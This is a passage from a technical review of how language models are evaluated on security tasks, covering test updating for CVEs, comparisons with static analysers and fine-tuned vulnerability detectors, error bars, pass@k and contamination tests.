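Whether recall is counted by release, by CVE or by library can reverse a ranking, so Chen, Zhan and colleagues report all three. Their unchanged tests had higher recall than the US National Vulnerability Database when counted by release (83.0% to 75.4%), but lower recall when averaged by library (79.9% to 85.6%).

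DeepSeek-V3 outperformed TaRGET more consistently than GPT-4o did. DeepSeek-V3 did better than TaRGET on ten CVEs and worse on one, while GPT-4o did better on eight and worse on three. In each comparison, the two methods tied on the remaining 19 CVEs, usually with both scoring zero.

The models also succeeded on different flaws. GPT-4o solved 80 releases of CVE-2021-43797 and DeepSeek-V3 solved none, while the results were nearly reversed for the two 2019 flaws in the same library. Running both models and keeping whichever test worked would have solved at least 404 tasks, or 59%. Combining TaRGET and the editor in the same way would have solved at least 243, no more than GPT-4o solved alone. In Garg and Degiovanni's experiment, by contrast, combining models would have helped little.

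### What the models' lead means

Two general-purpose models with no training for the task matched or beat tools built for closely related jobs. A team that needs to update security tests could reasonably start with a general model instead of collecting thousands of past repairs to train a specialized one. But a team that already uses an IDE would lose little by trying its quick fixes first, because they handled 130 releases of netty-codec-http as well as DeepSeek-V3 did.

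Research on ordinary tests supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Unit Test Update through LLM-Driven Context Collection and Error-Type-Aware Refinement*, put general models into a system that gathers relevant code and retries after errors. On 195 real updates from seven Java projects, its best version produced passing tests in 86.7% of cases, ahead of TaRGET and another fine-tuned model. That result is for the whole system, though, so it is weaker evidence of how a general model performs from a single prompt.

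TaRGET was trained to make tests pass, but in this task a successful test has to fail in a particular way, because the failed assertion reveals the flaw. Chen and colleagues observe that TaRGET often misses tests that pass on the new release when they should fail. The comparison therefore doesn't show that general models are better at the task TaRGET was trained for.

They also report that 16 of the 30 CVEs needed changes outside the test's functions. TaRGET can't make such changes, so it could have succeeded on at most 14 CVEs. It succeeded on five. It would not run on two CVEs, which count as failures in its score. For seven CVEs, covering 128 releases, the full system didn't need to change the test's code, which is the only thing TaRGET can change.

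TaRGET's score may have fallen from 80.0% on its own benchmark to 32.2% here for several reasons besides weak repair ability. Its own benchmark contains only repairs that are confined to one block of code and short enough for TaRGET's input limit. That benchmark also identifies the lines to repair, which helps because in 41% of the cases the error message pointed only to lines that didn't need changing.

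IntelliJ IDEA is an even less natural competitor, because its quick fixes are meant to save a programmer some typing and leave the rest to the programmer. Its score of 22.6% is the share of tests that needed only those fixes.

### Unequal information

The full system's lead is harder to interpret because the system had information the plain models lacked. Knowing what changed in the code matters a lot in this kind of work. When Saboor Yaraghi and colleagues fine-tuned without the program's changes, the share of exact matches on their benchmark fell from 66.1% to 28.7%.

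General models also benefit from context. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 500 recent cases from 15 Java projects. The models did best when given the failure log, the program changes and related unchanged code together. Applying these findings to OpenAI's Codex agent raised its success rate on the hard cases by two thirds in relative terms.

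*Byam* (2025) reports a similar result for the related task of repairing programs that no longer compile after a library update. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, repairing 27% of the failed builds. The models did better when the prompt listed the differences between the two library versions and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

DeepSeek-V3 scored 38.1% without the most useful information and 84.2% in the full system. Because the model was the same, the gap can't reflect a difference in underlying ability, and 38.1% isn't the limit of what the model can do. But the full system added both information and further attempts, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

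When Chen and colleagues switched off parts of their system one at a time, the score fell to between 67% and 73%, so no single part explains the whole gain. None of these versions gave DeepSeek-V3 the same information but only one attempt, which would have been the most informative comparison with the plain model. The full system did worse than DeepSeek-V3 alone on CVE-2022-24197, solving none of the five releases that the plain model solved.

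### Flaws published after training

The 30 CVEs date from 2013 to 2024, and the models may have seen tests for some of these flaws during training. Chen and colleagues argue that memory can't explain their system's success, because DeepSeek-V3 scored far lower on its own. This is a fair argument about the gain over the plain model, since both have the same memory, but it doesn't show how much memory contributed to the plain model's 38.1% or GPT-4o's 35.2%.

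They also tested five CVEs published between June and September 2025, after the release of the DeepSeek-V3 version they used. The full system solved 310 of 312 tasks, or 99.4%. This is good evidence that it can handle new flaws, although one CVE supplied 192 of the tasks, and a score so far above 84.2% suggests these five were easier than the original 30. The check didn't include GPT-4o, plain DeepSeek-V3, TaRGET or the editor, so it can't show whether the models' lead over the conventional tools would hold on flaws absent from their training data.

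### A similar test in Python

*CROSSPLOIT* (Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 127 similar tasks from Python web software. The best of 18 agent configurations, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands harness, solved 58.3%, compared with 8.7% for an adapted older tool that could change only the test's input. An agent's answer counted only if it passed an execution check written for the task's CVE and two reviewers confirmed that the disclosed flaw had caused the result. The older tool had to pass only the execution check. Each method ran once per task.

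## Language models against static analysers and fine-tuned detectors

Many software teams already use static analysers to look for security flaws, so an evaluator can run one on the same code as a language model and compare the findings. The evaluator can also compare the language model with a fine-tuned detector, a model trained on thousands of functions labelled vulnerable or safe. The results of both comparisons depend heavily on where the test cases came from.

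### How a static analyser reaches a finding

CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, turns source code into a database that includes graphs of how data moves through the program. It then runs queries that look for particular weaknesses, as *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes. Many of these queries use taint analysis. They list the places where outside data enters a program (sources), the operations where it could do harm (sinks) and the functions that make it safe. If data can get from a source to a sink without passing through any of those functions, the analyser reports a flaw. For example, it would flag a program that puts a name from a web form unchanged into a database query.

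Among other static analysers, Semgrep checks code against sets of rules, Snyk Code combines rules with machine learning, and the simpler Flawfinder mostly looks for calls to functions known to be risky.

A static analyser misses weaknesses its rules don't cover, and it raises false alarms when code is safe for a reason the rules don't consider. CodeQL, for example, had queries for only some of the CWEs that *Security of LLM-generated Code* set out to test. In *Secure Coding with AI* (Belozerov, Barclay and Sami, 2025), Flawfinder flagged a call that measures the length of a string, which is dangerous if the string has no end marker. The string was a constant written into the program, so it always had one. GPT-4o did not flag the call.

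A language model has no fixed list of rules, so it can detect a flaw that no rule covers, but it can also report one that doesn't exist. In Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, models described the latest versions of some libraries as outdated. Belozerov and colleagues gave three models a single line of code that prints a fixed message and told them in the prompt that they "must find security issues". GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each listed four CWEs for the line, which the instruction may have encouraged.

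### A test built from scanner alerts

To test models on code from real use, Belozerov and colleagues took C, C++ and C# snippets from DevGPT, a collection of conversations between developers and ChatGPT. In October 2024 they gave GPT-4o 26 files with 32 confirmed security issues. It found 18 and fixed 17, and they concluded that it wasn't reliable enough to work unsupervised.

However, the 32 issues all came from static analysers. Belozerov and colleagues ran four of them (Snyk, Semgrep, Flawfinder and CppCheck), kept only files with at least one alert, and then read the alerts to decide which were real. Together, the analysers therefore found all 32 by construction, and GPT-4o could at best have tied with them. The researchers did not score the further issues the models reported, so the test can't show what a model finds that analysers miss, or how many of its extra reports are false.

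Even on this list, no single analyser did better than GPT-4o. In the published results, Flawfinder found 17 of the 32 issues, Snyk found 10, Semgrep 8 and CppCheck 3. The list includes the harmless call on constant text, which counts as one of GPT-4o's 14 misses.

In September 2025, Belozerov and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and a larger set of 56 issues. GPT-4.1 found 46, Claude Opus 4.1 found 45 and GPT-5 found 44. Four of the original issues, including the call on constant text, were no longer on the list. Of the 28 issues in both tests, GPT-4o had found 16 and the newer models found 21 to 23. Some of this gain may come from memorisation, because the dataset and an earlier version of the paper were online by then.

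### Flaws that did not come from scanner alerts

Gnieciak and Szandala prepared ten small C# projects with 63 known flaws and ran three analysers and three models on them. Adding up their results over all ten projects gives:

| Tool | Reports | Correct reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 15 | 13 | 87% | 21% |
| CodeQL | 26 | 21 | 81% | 33% |
| Snyk Code | 57 | 42 | 74% | 67% |
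| Mistral Large | 61 | 48 | 79% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 | 52 | 74% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 55 | 74% | 87% |

The models found more of the flaws, but a larger share of SonarQube's and CodeQL's reports were correct. The published precision averages are higher for the models, at 72% to 78%, than for SonarQube (57%) and CodeQL (63%), but they score a tool's precision as zero on any project where it reported nothing. This penalises the tool twice, since reporting nothing already lowers its recall.

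The set-up favoured the models in several ways. Each project had only about 3,000 to 5,000 characters of code, so all of it fitted into one prompt. The prompt also named every type of flaw that Gnieciak and Szandala list as present in the projects. They ignored a flaw's position within a file when scoring the models, which always got it wrong, but not when scoring the analysers. These advantages probably don't fully explain GPT-4.1's lead over CodeQL, but they could explain Mistral Large's lead over Snyk Code, which was only six flaws.

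Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) used larger programs and a stricter check in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*. ("SAST" stands for static application security testing.) Their benchmark has 108 flaws in 20 open-source web applications, and 62 of the flaws involve more than one file. A tool got credit only if it named the right type of flaw and located it to within two lines, which for most flaws meant finding both the source and the sink. Snyk Code found 89 flaws. Claude Code's built-in security review, running on Claude Opus 5, found 85:

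| | Claude Code found it | Claude Code missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Snyk Code found it** | 73 | 16 |
| **Snyk Code missed it** | 12 | 7 |

The four-flaw difference could easily be chance. The more useful result is that the two tools together found 101 flaws, as many as all seven tools scored under this rule found combined. Most of the 16 that only Snyk Code found were within a single file. Of the 12 that only Claude Code found, seven crossed files, and some were errors in checking user permissions.

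Some of Claude Code's misses reflect its instructions. The built-in review excludes one type of flaw and reports two others only at very high confidence. Claude Code found 9 of the 20 flaws of these three types, while Snyk Code found 18. When Tal and colleagues replaced the built-in review with their own audit prompt, the same model found 16.

The location rule greatly affects some tools' scores. OpenAI's Codex Security, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found 34 flaws under the two-line rule but identified the right file for 80. Allowing ten lines would add 37 flaws to its score and none to Snyk Code's. Snyk Code and Claude Code with Opus 5 remained the top two under all 20 alternative scoring rules that Tal and colleagues tried.

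Tal and colleagues didn't take the flaws from any tool's findings, but they all work for Snyk, which sells Snyk Code. They took some flaws from deliberately vulnerable demonstration programs and planted others with an AI coding assistant. The models used for planting included the three GPT-5.6 versions they later tested, and they did not record which model planted each flaw. The AI tools also reported at least seven real flaws that were missing from their list. A correct report can therefore count as a false alarm, so they treat measured precision as a lower bound.

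Weaker models do much worse. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested agents built on open models such as Qwen2.5, and recall did not exceed 25% in any condition.

### Why fine-tuned detectors can look better than they are

A fine-tuned detector learns whatever features separate vulnerable functions from safe ones in its training data. These features may be unrelated to the flaw, such as one project's coding style. If the test functions come from the same dataset, the same features also work on them and inflate the detector's score.

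Panebianco, Isgrò and colleagues, in *Guessing As A Service*, compared four zero-shot models with PDBERT, a detector that other researchers had fine-tuned on part of the Big-Vul dataset. The test set was 31,326 other Big-Vul samples, 21% of them vulnerable. The last row shows what a rule that flags everything would score:

| | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
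| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| PDBERT | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| *Flag everything* | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

No zero-shot model had a precision above 0.46, and Llama's F1 was barely higher than the score from flagging every sample. CodeQwen flagged 56% of the vulnerable samples and 25% of the safe ones, so Panebianco and colleagues are too harsh when they compare it to random guessing, as they do with some of the models. They chose models that a small company could afford, using compressed versions of three small open models and OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, so the results are weak evidence about stronger models.

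Panebianco and colleagues doubted PDBERT's far better score, so they tested the model on 12 hand-picked snippets, six of them vulnerable. It labelled all 12 safe. They conclude that PDBERT had overfitted, meaning it had learned patterns peculiar to its training data.

Six missed flaws are limited evidence of overfitting. A detector that caught 43% of flaws would miss six in a row about 3% of the time, and short textbook examples differ from the project code in Big-Vul. But overfitting is plausible, because even a classifier that only counts words does well on Big-Vul.

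Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of the same idea in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* They built two datasets around the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. In one, the safe examples are patched versions of those functions, and in the other they are unrelated functions. They fine-tuned five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on each dataset. Qwen3-8B's results are typical:

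| Safe examples in training | Safe examples in the test | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 84% | 23% | 84% |
| Unrelated | Patched | 97% | 94% | 73% |
| Patched | Patched | 72% | 62% | 66% |

The detector trained with unrelated functions did well until the test included patched code, when it flagged nearly everything. Huang and colleagues call this the "semantic trap" because the model learns to recognise the kind of code in which flaws occur, but not to tell whether the flaw is still there. Its F1 of 73% on patched code is about what flagging everything would score.

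F1 ranks the two training methods in the wrong order. On patched code, the detector trained with unrelated functions has the higher F1, but it flags vulnerable functions only 3 percentage points more often than patched ones, compared with 10 points for the detector trained on patched code.

Huang and colleagues also trained versions of each model to write out their reasoning first. For Qwen3-8B trained with unrelated functions, this cut the false-alarm rate on patched code from 94% to 60%, but the share of vulnerable functions it flagged also fell, from 97% to 63%. The gap between the two rates hardly changed because the model mostly flagged fewer functions of both kinds. Reasoning made the detectors more stable. Harmless edits such as renaming a parameter lowered their F1 by at most about one point, compared with 4 to 7 points for the versions without reasoning.

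Qwen3-8B can also reason without fine-tuning, so its zero-shot and fine-tuned results can be compared directly. On patched code, the zero-shot model flagged 28% of vulnerable functions and 25% of patched ones. After fine-tuning on patched code with reasoning, it flagged 49% and 43%. F1 rose from 38% to 54%, but the gap between the two rates grew only from 3 points to 6, so most of the F1 gain came from flagging more functions. Fine-tuning helped much more with unrelated functions, where the gap grew from 7 points to 34.

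### Training on matched groups

If unrelated safe functions teach a detector the wrong lesson, better-matched examples might help. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Cyber-JEV*. They arranged their training data in groups. In most groups, a vulnerable function appears with its fixed version and as many as two others from the same file that the fix left alone. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to give the vulnerable function the highest score in its group. For a group with scores *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₘ, where *s*₀ belongs to the vulnerable function, the training penalty is

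*L* = log(e^*s*₀ + e^*s*₁ + … + e^*s*ₘ) − *s*₀.

The penalty shrinks as *s*₀ rises above the other scores. Adding the same amount to every score in the group doesn't change the penalty, so learning that a whole project or file looks risky doesn't reduce it. A second part of the training uses ordinary classification on a separate set of labelled functions to keep scores comparable across projects.

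Zhao and colleagues tested the result, an ensemble of five such models, on 7,270 functions, of which 322 were vulnerable. They compared it with Jev 1.13, a commercial model that also scores functions. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random vulnerable function gets a higher score than a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. They also checked how often each method scored a vulnerable function above its own patched version, using 271 pairs and counting ties as half:

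| | AUROC | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-JEV | 0.814 | 47.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned without the groups | 0.804 | 32.8% |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.743 | 50.7% |
| Function length (longer is riskier) | 0.688 | 16.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, zero-shot | 0.640 | 39.5% |

The matched groups barely changed AUROC but improved the ranking of pairs by about 15 percentage points. They also cut Cyber-JEV's false alarms by 11%, from 2,770 to 2,466, at thresholds that caught almost the same number of flaws (264 and 263).

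The effect was larger on 1,924 safe functions from the public archives that had supplied most of the vulnerable examples. A model trained on the vulnerable examples without matched safe ones flagged 94% of these safe functions as vulnerable, apparently because it had learned to recognise the archives. Adding only the patched versions to the training data lowered the rate to 90%. Cyber-JEV's full method, with unchanged functions and the ranking penalty, lowered it to 41.5%.

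Cyber-JEV still ranked fewer than half of the 271 pairs correctly, no better than chance. Doubling the weight of the ranking penalty raised the share ranked correctly to 52.8% but lowered AUROC by 0.026. When Zhao and colleagues let Cyber-JEV raise 4,031 alerts, the number Jev raises by default, it caught 306 of the 322 flaws, but the other 3,725 alerts (92%) were false. A reviewer would have to read more than half of the test set, or about 13 functions for each real flaw found.

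Zhao and colleagues did not run a static analyser on these functions, and the small Qwen model was their only zero-shot comparison. Cyber-JEV's lead over that model doesn't show that fine-tuned detectors beat strong general models.

### What a fair baseline needs

Each method should get the same inputs, in a form it can use. An analyser that traces data between files can't use that ability on a single function, and many of the DevGPT snippets were incomplete and would not compile. Hints and scoring should also match. If the prompt names the flaw types to look for, the evaluator can restrict the analyser to rules for those types. If one method isn't scored on where it locates a flaw, the other shouldn't be either.

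The methods should also have the same budget. Snyk Code scanned Tal and colleagues' 20 applications in 8 minutes, while the AI tools scored under the same rule took between 2.4 and 8.9 hours. A team could use those hours to run a second analyser or have a person review the code. But spending more doesn't guarantee more findings. Codex Security cost 35 times as much with GPT-5.6 Sol as with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, and found 11 fewer flaws. Reviewers' time is also part of the budget, so it makes sense to compare methods at the same number of alerts, as Zhao and colleagues did.

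The test set should be independent of the systems being compared. This rules out flaws that one of the analysers found, flaws that one of the models planted, and samples from a dataset used to train a detector. Flaws that outside researchers reported after the models were trained come closest to meeting this condition. Some of those researchers may have used an analyser, so the evaluator should record how each flaw was found.

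Finally, the results should include a trivial baseline that flags everything as vulnerable. If a share *b* of the test set is vulnerable, this baseline has a precision of *b* and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2*b* / (1 + *b*). This F1 is 0.08 on Zhao and colleagues' functions, 0.35 on Panebianco and colleagues' samples and about 0.73 on Huang and colleagues' patched code. A detector with an F1 of 0.6 would therefore be far above the baseline on the first test set but below it on the last.

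Function length is worth trying as a predictor of vulnerability in both directions. In Zhao and colleagues' test, treating longer functions as riskier gave a better AUROC than the zero-shot model. Because patches usually add code, treating shorter functions as riskier would have correctly ranked 83% of their pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, far more than any model they tested on those pairs.

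## Sampling error, memorised answers and leaks in the test set-up

Two equally able models can get different scores by luck. A model can also score well because it memorised the answers in training or found them in the test set-up. More tasks and more runs reduce the effect of luck, but they don't correct for memorised or leaked answers.

### How precise a pass rate is

Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the PoC on 90.2% of Le and colleagues' 112 bugs. On another 112 bugs of the same kind, it would probably have scored a little higher or lower. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

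SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score contains the true rate about 95% of the time. For Opus 4.7, the standard error is √(0.902 × 0.098 / 112), or 2.8 percentage points, so the margin is about ±5.5 points. A score of 56% on 22 tasks would have a margin of about ±21 points, giving a range of 35% to 77%. Halving a margin takes four times as many tasks.

The standard error formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. GPT-4o repaired none of the 23 CVEs in VulnRepairEval, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. But a model with a 12% chance of repairing each CVE would also fail on all 23 about one time in 20.

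Differences between models are less certain than single scores. Opus 4.7 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 5.4 points on the PoC check. If the two models had worked on separate sets of bugs, the margin on that difference would be ±8.6 points. They worked on the same bugs, so an evaluator can compare them bug by bug, which removes some of the variation because the same bugs tend to be hard for both. Miller's formula for this comparison is

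SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂),

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' results. If *r* were 0.5, the margin would shrink to ±6.2 points, still wider than the gap. Opus 4.7's lead of 12.5 points over Sonnet 4.0 is too large to put down to chance, even without this adjustment.

All these margins are calculated as if the tasks were a random sample of the bugs the reader cares about, so they don't account for bias in how the tasks were chosen. Le and colleagues used only projects they could build and test in under half an hour, and they expect that their sample contains too many well-maintained ones.

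### Tasks that share a vulnerability

The formula for the standard error also assumes that each task adds new information. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, the 20 trials in each run come from four flaws, each tested with five prompts. The three closed models found one flaw with every prompt, and every model missed another flaw in every trial. For those two flaws, testing five prompts gave little more information than testing one would have. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 63% of its 60 trials over three runs. The margin of error would be ±12 points if the trials were independent, but four flaws are a very weak basis for predicting how the model would do on a fifth.

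Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies to language models:

*D* = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1).

Here *m* is the average number of tasks in a group, and *ρ* measures how closely results within a group agree, with 0 for no relationship and 1 for identical results. Dividing the number of tasks by *D* gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. For example, 100 tasks in groups of five with a *ρ* of 0.5 are as informative as about 33 independent tasks. If *ρ* is 1, the number falls to 20, one for each group.

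Miller gives a method for estimating from the results how much grouped tasks increase the standard error. On three general benchmarks, accounting for the groups made the standard error between 1.1 and 3 times as large. The increase is greater for GPT-4o's score of 35.2% on the 689 Java test-updating tasks, which come from only 30 CVEs. Treating each CVE as a group widens the margin from ±3.6 points to at least ±25. Even that margin may be too narrow, because such estimates tend to be too low with fewer than about 50 groups, according to work that *GYROval* cites.

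Repeated attempts at one task form a group too, so ten attempts at each of 20 tasks are not 200 independent results. Repetition reduces the error that comes from the model's randomness, but not the error that comes from the choice of tasks. In an example where the model's chance of success ranges evenly from zero to certain across tasks, Miller shows that four attempts per task halve the variance (the square of the standard error). More attempts could cut it by at most two thirds.

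### One attempt or several

Many papers report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only failures.

Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at a task. The other 7 attempts are failures, so pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. Of the 252 possible sets of five attempts, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. A benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all its tasks.

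Pass@1 is the relevant figure for a developer who takes the model's first answer. Pass@5 matters when somebody can tell which of five answers is good, for example by running reliable tests on five patches. Attackers are often in this position, because a successful attempt is obvious and a failed one may do them little harm. For a yes-or-no question about whether code is vulnerable, pass@5 is useless without a way to check the answers, because five random guesses would include the right answer 97% of the time.

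If every failure is damaging, as in a system that installs patches without review, the better measure is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, written pass^k. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) calculated all three figures for agents on 500 general software-repair tasks. One agent, built on the open model DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had had the same 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88%. The actual pass@5 was much lower because many tasks were beyond the agent however often it tried.

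### Identical runs and reworded prompts

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 agent configurations ten times without changing anything. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a paper that reports one run per model could find a two- or three-point improvement where none exists. The variation between runs would be roughly twice as large on a test with 112 tasks instead of 500.

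Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and setting it to zero did not make the runs identical. Small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic can change a word, and an agent's later steps build on that word. Setting the temperature to zero also changed what the test measured. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Security verdicts also vary between runs of the same prompt. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) put 26 prompts through two pipelines ten times each, using four Claude models. On average, 81% of a prompt's runs produced its most common verdict. Depending on the model and pipeline, only 4 to 11 of the 26 prompts got the same verdict all ten times.

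A model's overall score can stay the same across runs even when its individual results change. In the WordPress plugin tests, Qwen 3.5 found the known flaw in 35% of trials in each of three runs. But for half of the combinations of plugin and prompt, it found the flaw in some runs and missed it in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the same result in every run for 95% of combinations, partly because it kept missing the same flaws.

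This variation is useful to someone looking for flaws. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) scanned the same version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with GPT-5 mini. On average, three scans together contained 76% of the findings from all ten, and five contained 86%. However, the number of real vulnerabilities did not necessarily rise in proportion to the number of findings.

The wording of the prompt also affects results, in ways that are hard to predict. In the plugin tests, naming the type of flaw generally helped, while a longer prompt with a step-by-step method made little difference. MiniMax M2.5 was an exception, doing best with a short prompt that didn't name the flaw and worst with a detailed one that did. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) found that solved examples improved vulnerability detection for one of four models and worsened it for the other three. Asking Qwen2.5-Coder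 32B to reason step by step raised its F1 but lowered the share of pairs in which it could tell the vulnerable version from the patched one.

An evaluator who tries several prompts and reports the best result usually overstates the model's performance, because the best prompt scored highest partly by luck. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another.

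### Looking for answers in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test items or their answers. The most direct test is to search that data, but few developers publish it. StarCoder's developers do, and they also provide a search tool. *VulKey* (2026) used the tool to check 435 samples from PrimeVul and found that 13 overlapped with the training data. The paper's StarCoder-based repair system fixed only two of the 13, so memorisation can't have added much to its score.

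Contamination can matter far more on other benchmarks. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier finding that StarCoder's training data included 108 problems from the programming benchmark APPS. The model's pass@1 on those problems was 4.9 times its score on the rest. Some of that gap could arise because the leaked problems were easier, but a factor of nearly five is hard to explain without memorisation.

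When the training data is secret, evaluators usually test on flaws published after the model's training cutoff, the date when its data ends. This works less well for code. *SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that programmers constantly copy and reuse code, so a file with a recent date may contain old code. A paper's date can also mislead. PrimeVul's paper appeared at a conference in 2025, but the dataset had been on GitHub since March 2024, and the fixes in it are older still.

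New flaws are also scarce, so the samples are again small. The full system in the Java comparison succeeded on nearly every release of five CVEs from 2025. Even a perfect result on five independent flaws would be compatible with a true success rate of about 55%.

### Rewriting the code

Another way to test for contamination is to change the code's appearance without changing what it does. A model that can analyse the code should score about as well on the new version, so a clear drop suggests that its original score depended on memorisation.

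Li and colleagues turn this into a test for individual samples. They make several versions of each sample by renaming functions and variables, then measure how well the model predicts the text of the original and of each version. If the model predicts the original better than any of the rewritten versions, they classify the sample as leaked. To check the method, they further trained two open models on half of a dataset. After one pass through the data, the method classified 75% of samples correctly for one model and 70% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The method is useful for estimating how much of a benchmark has leaked, but too unreliable to prove that a model has seen a particular CVE.

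De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, applied the idea to ordinary Java bugs. They renamed variables, replaced one kind of loop with another and rearranged conditions, then asked seven models to repair both versions ten times. On Defects4J, a widely used collection of older bugs, every model did worse on the rewritten code:

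| Model | Original code | Rewritten code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 19.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.6% | 18.7% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 13.9% | 6.1% |

These percentages cover only bugs that the model had repaired at least once in their original form. Some of those successes were luck, so the scores would probably have fallen a little even if De Koning and colleagues had repeated the original test. This effect should be largest for the weakest models. It can't explain cases such as a bug in the Jsoup library that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed in all ten attempts before the rewrite and in none after it.

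Two further results support memory as part of the explanation. In the four open models, the drop was largest for code that was most predictable to the model, a sign that the code may have been in its training data. On GitBug-Java, a set of bugs from 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did slightly better on the rewritten code than on the original. That comparison covers only 37 bugs for Claude and 17 for GPT-4o. The models' training data also ran to about the end of the period in which the bugs were fixed, so it may have included this newer code.

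### The case against memorisation

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about some of the same data. They tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks and measured what they call the memorisation advantage. For tasks that start from code, they gave random names to more and more variables in five steps and recorded the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps. A score near zero means the new names made almost no difference.

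Researchers have often suspected that models memorised Defects4J and CVEfixes, a large collection of vulnerability fixes. But CVEfixes scored below 0.1 for every model, while the other vulnerability-detection datasets scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Defects4J scored 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models learned general patterns from these two collections rather than individual answers.

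Renaming variables may be too weak a test for that conclusion. De Koning and colleagues found that renaming alone rarely reduced the performance of the models they tested, except for Gemma 2. Performance fell more when they also changed the structure of the code. Djiré and colleagues themselves raise the related possibility that a model may recognise code despite a fair amount of alteration if its training data contains many copies of it. CVEfixes and Defects4J are popular enough for that to be plausible.

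A model could also score low on a detection task because it labels every function vulnerable. Renaming the variables would not change its answers, so it would score zero without having learned or memorised anything. Many models come close to doing this on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions.

The study is still a useful reason not to assume that a famous benchmark is contaminated. But its models have 7 to 33 billion parameters and are well behind those of December 2026, and earlier research found that larger models memorise more.

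### Giving the model a false hint

*Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands. A differentiated replication study on LLMs* (Camporese and Massacci, 2025) proposes a test for memorised fixes that misleads the model about where the flaw is. Repair studies often mark the faulty line in the prompt. Camporese and Massacci plan to move that mark 2, 4 or 8 lines up or down and count how many patches are still correct. A model that relies on the mark should usually fail, while one that remembers the published fix can ignore the mark and should succeed about as often whether the error is small or large.

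In one example, GPT-3.5 had to repair a nine-line Java function in which the faulty line was marked. It still produced the developer's fix when the mark was moved to a line containing only a curly bracket, but it produced a wrong patch when the mark was moved to the last statement of the function.

The paper is a registered report, which sets out hypotheses and methods before the experiment, so it has no results beyond this example. Even the example may not show memorisation, because the faulty line contains an unsafe conversion that a competent programmer might notice without a hint, and ignoring a mark on a bracket is sensible. Camporese and Massacci partly address this by including rewritten vulnerabilities with no published fix. If a model overcomes false hints on the originals but not on the rewritten ones, memory is the more likely explanation.

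The sample may be too small. The plan is to ask each model once per prompt, on a collection with as few as 50 suitable vulnerabilities. At a success rate of 30%, the margin of error would be about ±13 points, which makes it hard to show that two success rates are the same.

Le and colleagues argue that memory is not the main explanation for repair scores. A model that reproduced the official fix would pass both the developer's test and the PoC, but many patches pass only the PoC. This rules out exact recall for those patches, but not for the ones that pass both.

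### Finding the answer during the test

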